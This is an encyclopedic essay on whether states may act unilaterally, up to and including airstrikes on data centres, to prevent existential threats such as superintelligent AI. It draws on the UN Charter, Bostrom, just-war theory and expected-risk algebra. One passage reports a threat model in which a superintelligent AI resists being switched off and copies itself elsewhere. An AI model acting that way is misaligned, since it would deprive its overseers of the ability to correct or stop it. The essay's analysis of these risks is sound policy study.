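# Unilateral action by states to prevent existential threats

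## What acting alone means, and the rules it would break

Unilateral action against an existential threat means that one or a few states use pressure or force to stop a danger to all of humanity without the agreement of the rest of the world. Philosophers, lawyers and military strategists disagree about whether a state may ever do this. Supporters argue that humanity could not recover from some disasters, so waiting for general consent could be fatal. Critics answer that such action violates the rights of other states, and that the world would be more dangerous if every government acted on its own fears.

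Suppose a government is a few months from finishing an AI system that many of its own researchers think could kill everyone. Other governments ask it to stop, but it refuses, perhaps because it believes the researchers are wrong. The others take the matter to the UN Security Council, which can order measures against a state, but a veto blocks the resolution. One rival power knows where the data centre is and has aircraft that could reach it tonight. The dispute is over whether that power may attack the data centre, and what else it might do first.

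No government has yet faced this choice over AI, but the deadlock is easy to believe. At the Security Council in September 2026, the US representative opposed global governance of the technology, while China asked for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Two months later, a committee of the UN General Assembly split 79 to 57 over a draft on non-military uses of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Even a resolution of the full Assembly would only be a recommendation. The same governments also disagree over nuclear weapons. China and Russia vetoed a US-backed panel of sanctions experts on Iran's nuclear facilities, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. US and Israeli strikes had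 already started a war with Iran in February 2026, and vetoes also blocked Council resolutions to end it.

### Existential threats, coalitions and sovereignty

An existential threat is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) reaches a definition of this kind by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Only a risk that is both global and beyond recovery is existential. This excludes genocide, which can destroy a people for ever but is local in his scheme, and a world war with conventional weapons, after which humanity could eventually rebuild. Politicians often use the word for a danger to their own country, but the argument for overriding other states' rights depends on everybody being at stake.

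Bostrom also measures risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule it out then. This approach is sensible for decisions under uncertainty. It also means that a government could attack another country over a threat that fully met his definition of existential, and learn afterwards that nothing would have happened.

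Unilateral action is action by one state, or by a self-selected coalition, without the consent of the state affected or the authority of the Security Council. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech, where it suggests a single actor. Thirty governments that agree among themselves to blockade another state still lack that state's consent. They override its sovereignty, which is a state's legal right to govern its territory without interference by other states.

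Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but it has become the main example in the debate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. One reason is that it may come soon. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters now expect human-level AI within a decade. AI systems already do much of the engineering that goes into new AI, so the last steps could be fast. A mistake might also be impossible to correct, because a superintelligent system whose goals clashed with human ones would have reason to resist being switched off and could copy itself elsewhere. Rendall et al. think the only chance to stop such a system is before it reaches superintelligence.

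The argument depends mostly on that last claim. If it is true, a government that waits for proof has waited too long. But a government that wrongly believes it and bombs a data centre may start a war over a machine that was never going to hurt anyone. Rendall and his co-authors call the future of AI capabilities highly uncertain, and they recommend that the United States work on safety and avoid a race. Nuclear weapons, climate engineering and asteroids test the same reasoning under different conditions. An asteroid, for instance, has no government behind it that could refuse to cooperate.

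### Preemption and prevention

Preemption is the use of force against an attack that is about to happen. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai desert and Israel's leaders, who expected war within days, decided to strike first. Prevention is the use of force against a danger that may arise later. In 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, because Israel's government feared that it would help Iraq build a bomb some years later.

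Many authors use "preemption" for both preemptive and preventive action. In 2002, the George W. Bush administration announced a policy of "preemptive" action that extended to threats nobody thought imminent. The political scientist Stacie Goddard, cited by Noon Post, observes that Israeli leaders routinely describe their strikes as preemptive, although these often look more like preventive wars. The label came up again in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. The label is attractive because international law is much more permissive of preemption than of prevention, so how close the alleged attack was is a better guide than what the strike is called.

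Neither "preemption" nor "prevention" was coined with AI in mind. The government building the system plans no attack, but others fear an accident or a system that escapes its makers' control. Force against the project would nearly always be prevention, because opponents want to stop the work well before it becomes dangerous. Even force used at the last moment would not be preemption, because it would avert a disaster rather than an attack.

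### The rules of the UN Charter

The basic rules are in the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations. Article 2(1) makes all members equal in sovereignty. Article 2(4) forbids them to use force against another state's territory or political independence. It also forbids threats of force, which matters for any plan to deter a rival by threatening to bomb its laboratories. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in essentially domestic matters, unless the Security Council is enforcing its decisions against a threat to peace.

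One of the two exceptions to the ban on force is self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council at once. In 2004, a panel of experts advising the United Nations interpreted long-established law as also allowing a threatened state to strike first if an attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. Lawyers still disagree about how broadly to interpret "imminent". The government in the opening case faces a more basic difficulty, because an AI project in another country is not an armed attack, imminent or otherwise.

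The other exception is force that the Security Council authorises. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport and communications, and if it considers these inadequate it may act by air, sea or land under Article 42. The 2004 panel stressed that the Council can do this preventively, against a danger that is still distant. The Council can therefore lawfully stop a reckless project early, even by bombing it. A coalition cannot make that decision in the Council's place, because Article 53 bars regional organisations from enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, apart from an old clause about the enemy states of the Second World War.

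The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if nine other members vote for it, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*.

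A draft resolution can fail in the Security Council because a permanent member vetoes it or because it gets fewer than nine votes. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) describes both happening on one day in October 2026. Russia vetoed an American draft. The Council then voted on a Russian draft, which got three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto to block it.

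Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but it may still vote on sanctions or military measures. The United States and China, which lead the development of AI and are the countries most likely to build superintelligence, each have a veto. Either could therefore lawfully block any enforcement measure against its own laboratories, so the Council could not stop a superintelligence project in either country without that country's consent.

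States have often ignored these rules. The 2004 panel wrote that in the UN's first 44 years its members broke them and used military force "literally hundreds of times" while the Council was largely paralysed. It also believed that governments had come to expect more respect for the law since the end of the Cold War. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on whether that still holds.

### From export controls to war

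A government that wants to stop a foreign project has many options short of air strikes. The table lists possible actions from the mildest to the most serious, with an AI project as the target.

| Measure | What a state might do | Does it intrude on sovereignty? | Is it force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Refuse to sell advanced chips or the machines that make them | No, each state controls what leaves its own territory | No |
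| Sanctions | Freeze assets, ban trade, cut off banks | Disputed, since the pressure comes from outside | No |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt software, damage the power supply | Yes | Depends on the damage |
| Seizure of equipment | Stop a ship carrying chips, raid a site | Yes, unless the goods are on the seizing state's own territory | Usually, if armed forces carry it out |
| Air strikes | Bomb a data centre or chip factory | Yes | Yes |
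| War | Invade, or fight until the government gives in | Yes | Yes |

The Charter distinguishes sanctions from force. Article 41 lists the interruption of economic relations among measures "not involving the use of armed force", while Article 42 groups blockade with military operations. The 2004 panel described sanctions as a middle ground between war and words. Unlike the Council, a state that imposes sanctions alone cannot oblige others to join in, and the target will often complain of interference in its affairs. But "force" in Article 2(4) is usually read to mean armed force, and on that reading the state has not broken it.

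Sabotage is hard to classify. Secretly entering another country's computers or buildings to wreck a project intrudes on its sovereignty even if nobody notices. Many lawyers judge whether it is also a use of force by whether its effects resemble those of a conventional weapon. By that test, code that makes a power plant explode would probably count as force, while code that spoils a few weeks of training an AI model probably would not. A state cannot avoid the rule against force by hiring others. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that every state must refrain from organising or assisting violent civil strife or terrorism in another, in a passage that *Copy of Lecture 6 Public International Law 1* (2022) reproduces.

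The distinction determines whether the target country may respond with force. A country may protest and retaliate in kind if another harms its trade or disrupts its computers, but it has no right to go to war over it. An air raid that destroys a data centre is an armed attack, so Article 51 protects the target's right to fight back. Even if the target was building recklessly, it is legally the victim, and its allies may join in its defence.

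### Three motives

Governments that act alone against a dangerous project may want to save their own country, to protect humanity, or to keep a rival from getting ahead. Arguments for action often blend these motives, but the dangers that Rendall and colleagues find in an AI race help distinguish them. Losing control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, while being overtaken by a rival endangers only the countries left behind. If the rival's AI could find and destroy a country's nuclear submarines, that country might face conquest. If the AI merely made the rival richer and more influential, the country would only lose standing in the world.

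One rough test of a government's motive is whether it would halt the same project at home. A state that bombs its rival's data centre while still pursuing superintelligence itself has removed a competitor but left humanity facing the same danger. Outsiders will apply some version of this test, and can cite public statements when they do. In the September 2026 exchange that CNews reported, President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke of major powers trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. Outsiders would suspect an American strike on a Chinese laboratory of having that aim, even if its real purpose were to save humanity.

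Mixed motives do not necessarily make an action wrong. The panel that advised the United Nations proposed asking whether the primary purpose of a military action is to halt or avert the threat, whatever other purposes it has. The law, however, treats the three motives differently. A state that fears for its own survival may have a claim to self-defence, if there is an attack to defend against. Wanting to stay ahead of a rival does not justify force. Bostrom relied on concern for humanity when he defended force as a last resort, and the Charter's preamble allows for that motive in principle: "armed force shall not be used, save in the common interest". But the Security Council decides when force is in the common interest, and a state acting alone cannot claim that authority.

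## The case for force as a last resort

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* makes the best-known argument for using force to prevent human extinction, in about a page. Bostrom wants states to be prepared for a technology so dangerous that a single country could kill everyone through carelessness. He calls the action he proposes "preemptive", but it is really preventive.

The argument has six steps:

1. Some technologies could destroy humanity even if nearly every state controlled them responsibly, because one careless or hostile user would be enough.
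2. Agreement among all states takes a long time, and in many cases it is impossible.
3. Nobody can wait for a disaster to prove that the danger is real, because the first disaster might also be the last.
4. A case may therefore arise in which only force against a holdout, a state that refuses to join the others, would prevent an existential catastrophe.
5. In such a case the need to save humanity overrides the usual moral ban on violating a state's sovereignty.
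6. Powerful states therefore have a duty to be ready to use force as a last resort, and should win public support for it in advance.

The argument for force applies to few dangers. If one factory breaks a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the damage is small and other countries have time to respond, so Bostrom accepts that an imperfect ban may be enough. People normally learn to manage a technology by making mistakes with it, but they could not recover from a first mistake with a self-copying machine that consumes living matter.

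The argument's weak point is the step to force. Agreement may be impossible and delay may be fatal, but that does not mean bombing anyone would help. The argument also needs the premise that force would leave humanity safer than it would otherwise be. Bostrom describes a case in which this seems true but does not defend the premise in general.

### The nanotechnology example

Suppose a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom from a design and some chemicals. The same technology could produce replicators, bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Anyone who released them could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom assumes that replicators are much easier to build than a defence against them, and that designs for them may already be on the internet. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers, because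 scientists have published all but the last stages of the research.

Under those assumptions, the technology will spread to hostile governments and hate groups, and perhaps eventually to lone individuals, until somebody uses it. He concludes that the only option is to stop assemblers from spreading until a reliable defence is in place. States would limit their use for a time and accept thorough monitoring, but would not have to ban them. He hopes most governments would agree. The coalition would put pressure on those that refused and, if persuasion failed, use force or the threat of force to make them join.

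Making a country join is a more ambitious aim than destroying a laboratory. If the designs are public, a government that loses one assembler can build another, so the coalition needs inspectors inside the country for as long as the danger lasts. Inspectors can work there only if the government gives in and keeps its word, or if foreign troops stay to protect them. A single air raid would secure that access only if it frightened the government into compliance.

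Bostrom would allow a coalition to use force only if failure to act would make an existential catastrophe highly probable and the coalition had tried persuasion first. The attack should be strong enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, but no stronger. Afterwards, the coalition may owe compensation to the people of the country it attacked, since many of them bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions.

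Apart from compensation, these conditions are familiar from just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when a war is morally permissible. They are also vague on the most important points. He does not say how high a "high probability" is, or how much remaining risk is acceptable, so a worried government could easily convince itself that it had met both tests. Compensation is a useful condition because paying it would acknowledge that the attack wronged innocent people, and because a coalition that has to pay for what it destroys has a reason to destroy less.

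The example works because everyone in it knows that replicators are possible and that somebody will build them. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence, and the experts who fear it disagree widely about how likely it is to be fatal. In another respect, AI fits the argument better than nanotechnology does. Bostrom noted that nanotechnology would need no rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories, which makes it hard to find and suppress. The most advanced AI systems currently depend on huge data centres full of specialised chips, which an attacker could identify as targets.

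### Is dangerous development an act of aggression?

Bostrom argues that a government commits an act of aggression merely by deciding to develop the dangerous technology without sufficient regulation, even if it has threatened nobody, because the decision endangers the rest of the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions" would. On his view, that government is the aggressor even if another state uses force first, although ordinarily the state that uses force first is the aggressor.

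The comparison is arithmetically sound. About 70 per cent of the Earth's surface is ocean, so most missiles fired at random would land in water, and even one that hit a large city would kill millions of people rather than billions. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability).

But aggression usually means more than creating danger. Someone who fires missiles knows that they will destroy whatever they hit. A government that builds an assembler may want to cure diseases, and may sincerely believe that its safeguards are good enough. It behaves more like a drunk driver than an invader. The police may stop a drunk driver by force, but his driving does not count as an attack on other road users. If it did, the police could treat him as an enemy. A coalition that accuses a whole country of aggression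 will find it easy to treat its people as enemies.

According to Shue (2005), the Bush administration tried to show in its strategy that a state could use force first and still be acting defensively. Bostrom, conversely, claims that there can be aggression where nobody has used force. A government that accepts both claims can attack a country that has attacked no one and still call that country the aggressor.

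In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. He suggests that the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. By the standard of his 2002 paper, that decision looks like aggression against every country on Earth, including America's allies, though the Americans would have called it defence against an aggressor.

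Consistency is also a problem. The philosopher of law David Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*](#), points out that a rule based only on how likely and how deadly a harm is must apply to every source of harm. A state that willingly emits large amounts of greenhouse gas would then become a legitimate target, which he takes as a sign that the rule is too broad. The coalition in the nanotechnology example would keep some assemblers for its own use, so under the same rule it too would be an aggressor if its safeguards were inadequate.

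A more defensible version of the claim drops the word "aggression" and holds only that a government loses some of its right to be left alone when it imposes a grave risk on everyone without their consent and without adequate precautions. That justifies some kind of interference, but whether it justifies killing anyone is much harder to settle.

### What one state can supply and what one can ruin

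The case for acting alone is much easier to make for some threats than for others. The economist Scott Barrett explains why in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them. Some of these goods need only one supplier. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a single state with the right rockets could deflect it and save everyone.

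Other goods fail if any one country fails to do its part. Smallpox could come back from a single infected area, so eradicating it required health workers to stop its spread in every country, ending with Somalia in 1977. A ban on replicators would be equally fragile, because even if a hundred governments obeyed it, a violation by one other could kill their people.

A state that deflects an asteroid does not have to coerce anybody, although others may worry about its rockets. But when anyone can ruin a good for everyone, those willing to protect it cannot succeed by doing more themselves. They have to change the behaviour of the unwilling, and force is one way to do that. Bostrom warned that even bribery may fail, because each holdout can demand a higher price. Climate engineering has features of both cases. One state could probably cool the planet by itself by spraying reflective particles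 into the upper atmosphere, but other countries would have to live with the effects on their weather.

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people and governments have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident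 it is false.

The table sets out the vulnerabilities he describes.

| Vulnerability | Example | What might protect civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Intensive policing in every state, and global governance if some states refuse to provide it |
| Type 2a: powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating technology | A nuclear first strike that would leave the victim unable to hit back | Global governance |
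| Type 2b: many people gain from acts that are each slightly harmful | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance if some states refuse to do their share |
| Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger that nobody expects | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and better checks beforehand |

A race to build superintelligence can belong to type 2a. Bostrom notes that the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone less careful. Global governance would help because it could restrain all the competitors at once. It could do little about a type 0 danger, because even perfectly coordinated governments would go ahead with a technology they all believed to be safe.

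The holdout could be a well-run democracy. In one of his examples, a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, and the only protection is constant surveillance of everyone able to do it. A democracy might refuse to impose this because its constitution protects privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says other states would have grounds for complaint. Many people who would gladly coerce a tyrant will hesitate to coerce a democracy, although the danger to them is the same.

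Bostrom thinks that, for surviving a black ball, it does not matter whether an international institution or one dominant state holds the power to govern. In theory, it would be enough if a superpower could, in a dire emergency, "unilaterally ... impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world", and he adds that the means need not be fully legitimate. In Barrett's terms, a state strong enough to overrule every holdout has turned a good that anyone can ruin into one that it can supply alone.

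He allows hegemony, the dominance of one state, because he doubts that cooperation would come in time. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, and eliminating most of their weapons would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet in 1986 they still had about 70,000 warheads between them. Treaties take years to negotiate, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A black ball might give the world only days to respond, so a power that already exists would be more useful than an institution that governments are still designing.

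Bostrom concedes that surveillance and world government carry serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, there might be no rival society left to show that people could live better. The government might also become rigid or gradually stop serving the public interest. Bostrom doesn't say whether these dangers outweigh the benefits. But by his own definition, a permanent global tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, since it could destroy humanity's prospects without killing anyone. Any estimate of the risks therefore has to include the possibility that a hegemon that prevents one such catastrophe may cause another.

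### When force would lower the risk

Whether an attack makes humanity safer depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the risk of an existential catastrophe if nobody uses force. Let *q* be the risk that the original danger destroys humanity anyway, after the attack. Let *r* be the risk that the attack itself causes an existential catastrophe, most obviously by escalating into nuclear war. If *q* and *r* cover separate outcomes, the total risk after the attack is *q* + *r*, so force lowers the risk only if

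*p* > *q* + *r*.

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *r* | Risk after the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave danger, effective attack | 10% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4 points lower |
| Grave danger, attack that achieves little | 10% | 9% | 2% | 11% | 1 point higher |
| Small danger, perfect attack | 1% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1 point higher |

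In the first case the attack is worth considering, although it leaves a 6 per cent chance of disaster. In the last case the attack completely removes the original danger but still makes things worse, because the attack itself is twice as risky as that danger. If *q* were higher than zero, the result would be even worse.

It is tempting to answer that the survival of humanity is so important that even a 1 per cent risk justifies desperate measures. The algebra shows why this is wrong. Let *V* be the value of everything that an existential catastrophe would destroy. The expected loss without an attack is *pV*, and with an attack it is (*q* + *r*)*V*. The attack therefore saves

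(*p* − *q* − *r*)*V*.

In the grave case with an effective attack, this is 0.04*V*. If *V* is eight billion lives, the attack saves 320 million expected lives. In the case of the small danger, it is −0.01*V*, so the attack loses 80 million expected lives. If *V* also includes future generations and rises to a trillion lives, that expected loss grows to ten billion. A larger *V* multiplies the result but cannot change its sign.

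High stakes do matter once *p* is greater than *q* + *r*. Even if it causes no existential catastrophe, an attack kills people, destroys property and weakens the rules that keep states from attacking one another. Call this harm *C*. In expected value, the attack does more good than harm only if (*p* − *q* − *r*)*V* is greater than *C*. With eight billion lives at stake, reducing the risk by just a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation, more than almost any air raid would kill. The argument is therefore very powerful in favourable cases, and a small error in the estimates could lead a government to kill thousands of people for nothing.

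A supporter of force can answer the unfavourable case by assuming that the 2 per cent risk is of a war that would kill a billion people but leave humanity able to recover. Such a war is not existential, so it counts in *C* as 20 million expected deaths. Removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction prevents 80 million expected deaths, so the attack looks worthwhile again. This reasoning is valid, but it makes an attack easier to justify for anyone who describes the technology as fatal and the war as survivable. Bostrom treats an all-out war between the great nuclear powers as an existential risk because nobody can be sure that humanity would recover, although he does not say the same of a smaller nuclear exchange.

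His own rule of thumb, Maxipok, also supports comparing the probabilities. The rule is to maximise the chance of an outcome without existential disaster, so it permits neither of the attacks that raise the total risk, however good the motive.

The middle row of the table deserves more attention. For a technology as easy to hide as nanotechnology, *q* would stay high after almost any attack. It would also stay high after a strike that only delays the work, because *q* must include the danger that returns when the government rebuilds. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to develop a defence.

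An attack should also be compared with the best peaceful policy available, rather than with doing nothing, so *p* should be the risk under that policy. Suppose economic pressure could reduce the 10 per cent risk to 5 per cent without any danger of war. An attack that reduced it to 6 per cent would then be the worse choice. Bostrom's demand for persuasion first therefore has a mathematical basis as well as a moral one.

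Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*](#), also treat the use of force as a problem of this kind. They model the decision to attack a "rogue" state and argue that under certain conditions it may be proper to extend the right of self-defence to cover such an attack. A model can show which quantities matter, but people still have to estimate them. Bostrom put the overall chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more and described this as his subjective opinion. When the inputs are that uncertain, an action calculated to gain four points could easily turn out to be a loss.

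### The just-war objection

Some people would oppose preventive war even if the threat could be estimated reliably. Suppose the police are 90 per cent sure that a man will commit a murder next year. They may watch him, warn his intended victim, and arrest him once he starts to prepare, but they may not kill him. He has not attacked anyone and may still change his mind, and until he acts he has the same right to life as anyone else. Opponents of preventive war say the same about a foreign country's soldiers and engineers. A preventive attack kills them for something they have not yet done, and it also kills people who are not suspected of anything.

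This objection has a long history. Earlier just-war thinkers such as the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius resisted treating fear of an enemy's intentions as a reason to strike first, as Clough and Stiltner (2007), in *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword*](#), explain. In *War and Self-Defense* (2004), the philosopher David Rodin challenges the 2003 invasion of Iraq by asking how a state can claim self-defence when nobody has attacked it and there is no evidence that anybody is about to. He also asks how any war can count as self-defence. A person who fights off a mugger harms only the mugger, whereas a state at war kills conscripts and bystanders who may have had no part in the decision that made the war necessary.

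Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, also challenges the reasoning behind preventive war. As Luban presents it, the case for such a war is that it would protect something worth protecting and that it is better to fight now than later. Walzer fears that states which accepted this reasoning would fight endless pointless wars. He also doubts that anyone could calculate which policy saves more lives, because nobody can fight some wars and avoid others as an experiment. On Luban's reading, Walzer worries most that war would become a normal part of politics. Governments are always buying weapons and forming alliances, and if such decisions could justify an attack, the line between diplomacy and killing would almost disappear.

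Luban gives less weight to the rights of states, and objects instead to what would happen if most states followed a general rule permitting preventive war most of the time. Such a rule would have allowed either superpower to strike first in the Cold War, and would let India and Pakistan attack each other today. If it covered economic threats, it would also have excused Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, since Japan feared that the US Navy could cut off its imports. The rule would even create new threats, because each rival would have to fear that the other was about to act on it. Luban stresses that these problems would arise even if every government were honest.

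Luban makes an exception for preventive war against what he calls rogue states, which combine militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. His model is Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s. He argues that an attack by such a state can be imminent in the sense of being very likely, even if it is not close in time. Shue reads him as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, but Luban's rule would not have allowed the United States to invade Iraq on this ground, because only a potential victim may act and Luban thought Iraq's weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel.

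Bostrom's holdout fits this rule badly, because it may have no violent ideology and no wish to harm anyone, and Luban includes only threats whose gravity comes from the target's deliberate conduct. Luban also considers an attack that has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that it will happen at some point passes 80 per cent after a little more than 15 years, since 1 − 0.9¹⁵ is about 0.79. Luban refuses to call such an attack imminent, because a 10 per cent chance suggests that the other state has no real intention of attacking, and the total merely reflects the possibility of accidents or a change of mind. With a dangerous technology, however, accidents are the whole problem, and the yearly risks add up even if nobody intends a disaster.

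The rule that only potential victims may act was meant to keep the number of wars small, but it also stops working when the threat is existential. If a laboratory might kill everyone, every country is a potential victim, so the rule permits nearly 200 governments to attack the laboratory. Luban's reason for wanting a narrow rule is therefore stronger here than in the cases he discusses, but limiting action to potential victims no longer keeps the rule narrow.

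### Lesser evils and liability for risk

Bostrom uses the language of both main answers to the just-war objection. He argues that the attack is a lesser evil when he says that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the prohibition on violating sovereignty. He also calls reckless development aggression, which amounts to arguing that the people responsible have made themselves liable to attack.

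On the lesser-evil argument, a strike would wrong innocent people, but allowing extinction would be far worse. Many philosophers who would not kill one person to save five think that killing becomes permissible when enough lives are at stake. Walzer, one of them, argued that in a "supreme emergency" a community may break even the rule against killing civilians. He applied this to British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close, but did not excuse the bombing that continued after that danger had passed. His exception requires a threat that is both imminent and extraordinarily grave. Extinction is grave enough, but a distant or speculative danger of it would not qualify.

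The argument is strongest when the people of the target country would benefit too. They would also die in an existential catastrophe, so if attacking a data centre lowers the total risk from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, a citizen who lives far from it may be safer and might reasonably want the attack to go ahead. The data centre's night guard would not, because the attack replaces his small chance of death with a large one. Even the distant citizen could lose more than she gained if the attack started a conventional war, since the fighting might take place mostly in her country.

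The lesser-evil argument fails when the gain is small or doubtful. A raid is nearly certain to kill people, but it only lowers the probability of a disaster that might never have happened. Someone can accept killing a hundred people to save millions from certain death, and still refuse to do so if it would only reduce the risk of those deaths by an estimated half a percentage point. Luban's worry about general rules also applies here. If every government is allowed to act on its own view of the lesser evil, the resulting wars may kill more people than any single attack could save.

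According to the argument from liability, some of the people attacked have no complaint. Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), holds that a person who is morally responsible for an unjust threat can lose the right not to be harmed in defence against it. His best-known example is a driver who maintains his car well and drives carefully, but loses control through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if that is the only way to survive, because the driver chose to do something he knew could endanger others. If this is right, good intentions would not fully protect the directors of a reckless AI project from liability.

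Each motorist who leaves home imposes a tiny risk on others, but nobody may shoot him for that. He becomes liable to defensive force when his car is heading for someone. A dangerous project is more like a man who forces strangers to play Russian roulette. He puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at someone's head and starts to pull the trigger. The gun probably wouldn't fire, but a bystander may clearly use force to stop him before anyone knows where the bullet is, because the risk is high and the man has no right to impose it. If the chance of it firing were one in a million, the case for killing him would be far weaker, and taking away the gun would be more fitting.

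Liability is limited to people such as the head of government who rejected every warning and perhaps the senior scientists who knew the danger and continued. It does not extend to the cleaners or to patients in a hospital that shares the site's power supply. The attacker can justify killing these people only as a lesser evil, an argument that has its own difficulties. If the attacker is a coalition running an equally dangerous project, its own leaders are liable on the same grounds.

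Both arguments favour attacks that destroy equipment without harming people. Cutting the power to an empty building, or wrecking chips before anyone has installed them, is far easier to justify than killing a shift of engineers. It also avoids much of the just-war objection, which is mainly to killing people for things they have not done. A coalition planning such an attack would still have to consider how the other government might respond, since a raid that kills no one could start a war.

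## The case for enforcing a ban on superintelligence against states that refuse it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, apply reasoning much like Bostrom's about replicators to a technology that companies are openly trying to build. They believe that a superintelligence made anywhere with present methods would kill everyone, including its makers and people in countries that had banned it. On that view, a ban that exempts holdouts fails, because they can carry on until one of them builds a superintelligence.

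In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that if the United States alone halted development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They do not know how long it would then take to get from today's best systems to superintelligence, so these estimates cover only the time needed to catch up.

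### From a magazine article to a book

Yudkowsky brought this view to a wide audience with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), an article in TIME. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful AIs, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as methods improve. Armies and governments would get no exemption. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would run some risk of one to stop large training runs.

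The nuclear passage makes sense if AI is almost certain to be fatal. Suppose a strike would halve the danger from AI but add a 6 per cent risk of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. If the danger starts at 90 per cent, the total risk falls from 90 to 51 per cent. If it starts at 10 per cent, the total rises from 10 to 11 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that even this should persuade governments to halt AI development. But a halt by agreement need not involve fighting, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction is a much weaker reason to bomb a nuclear power.

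In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that few governments would refuse a ban if they understood the danger. They cite North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win. A leader who defied a ban would probably believe that superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and only a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Even that leader would probably not test the major powers if they made clear that they considered their own survival at stake. If one did, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that military force may be necessary, and they would accept a war if the other country chose to escalate.

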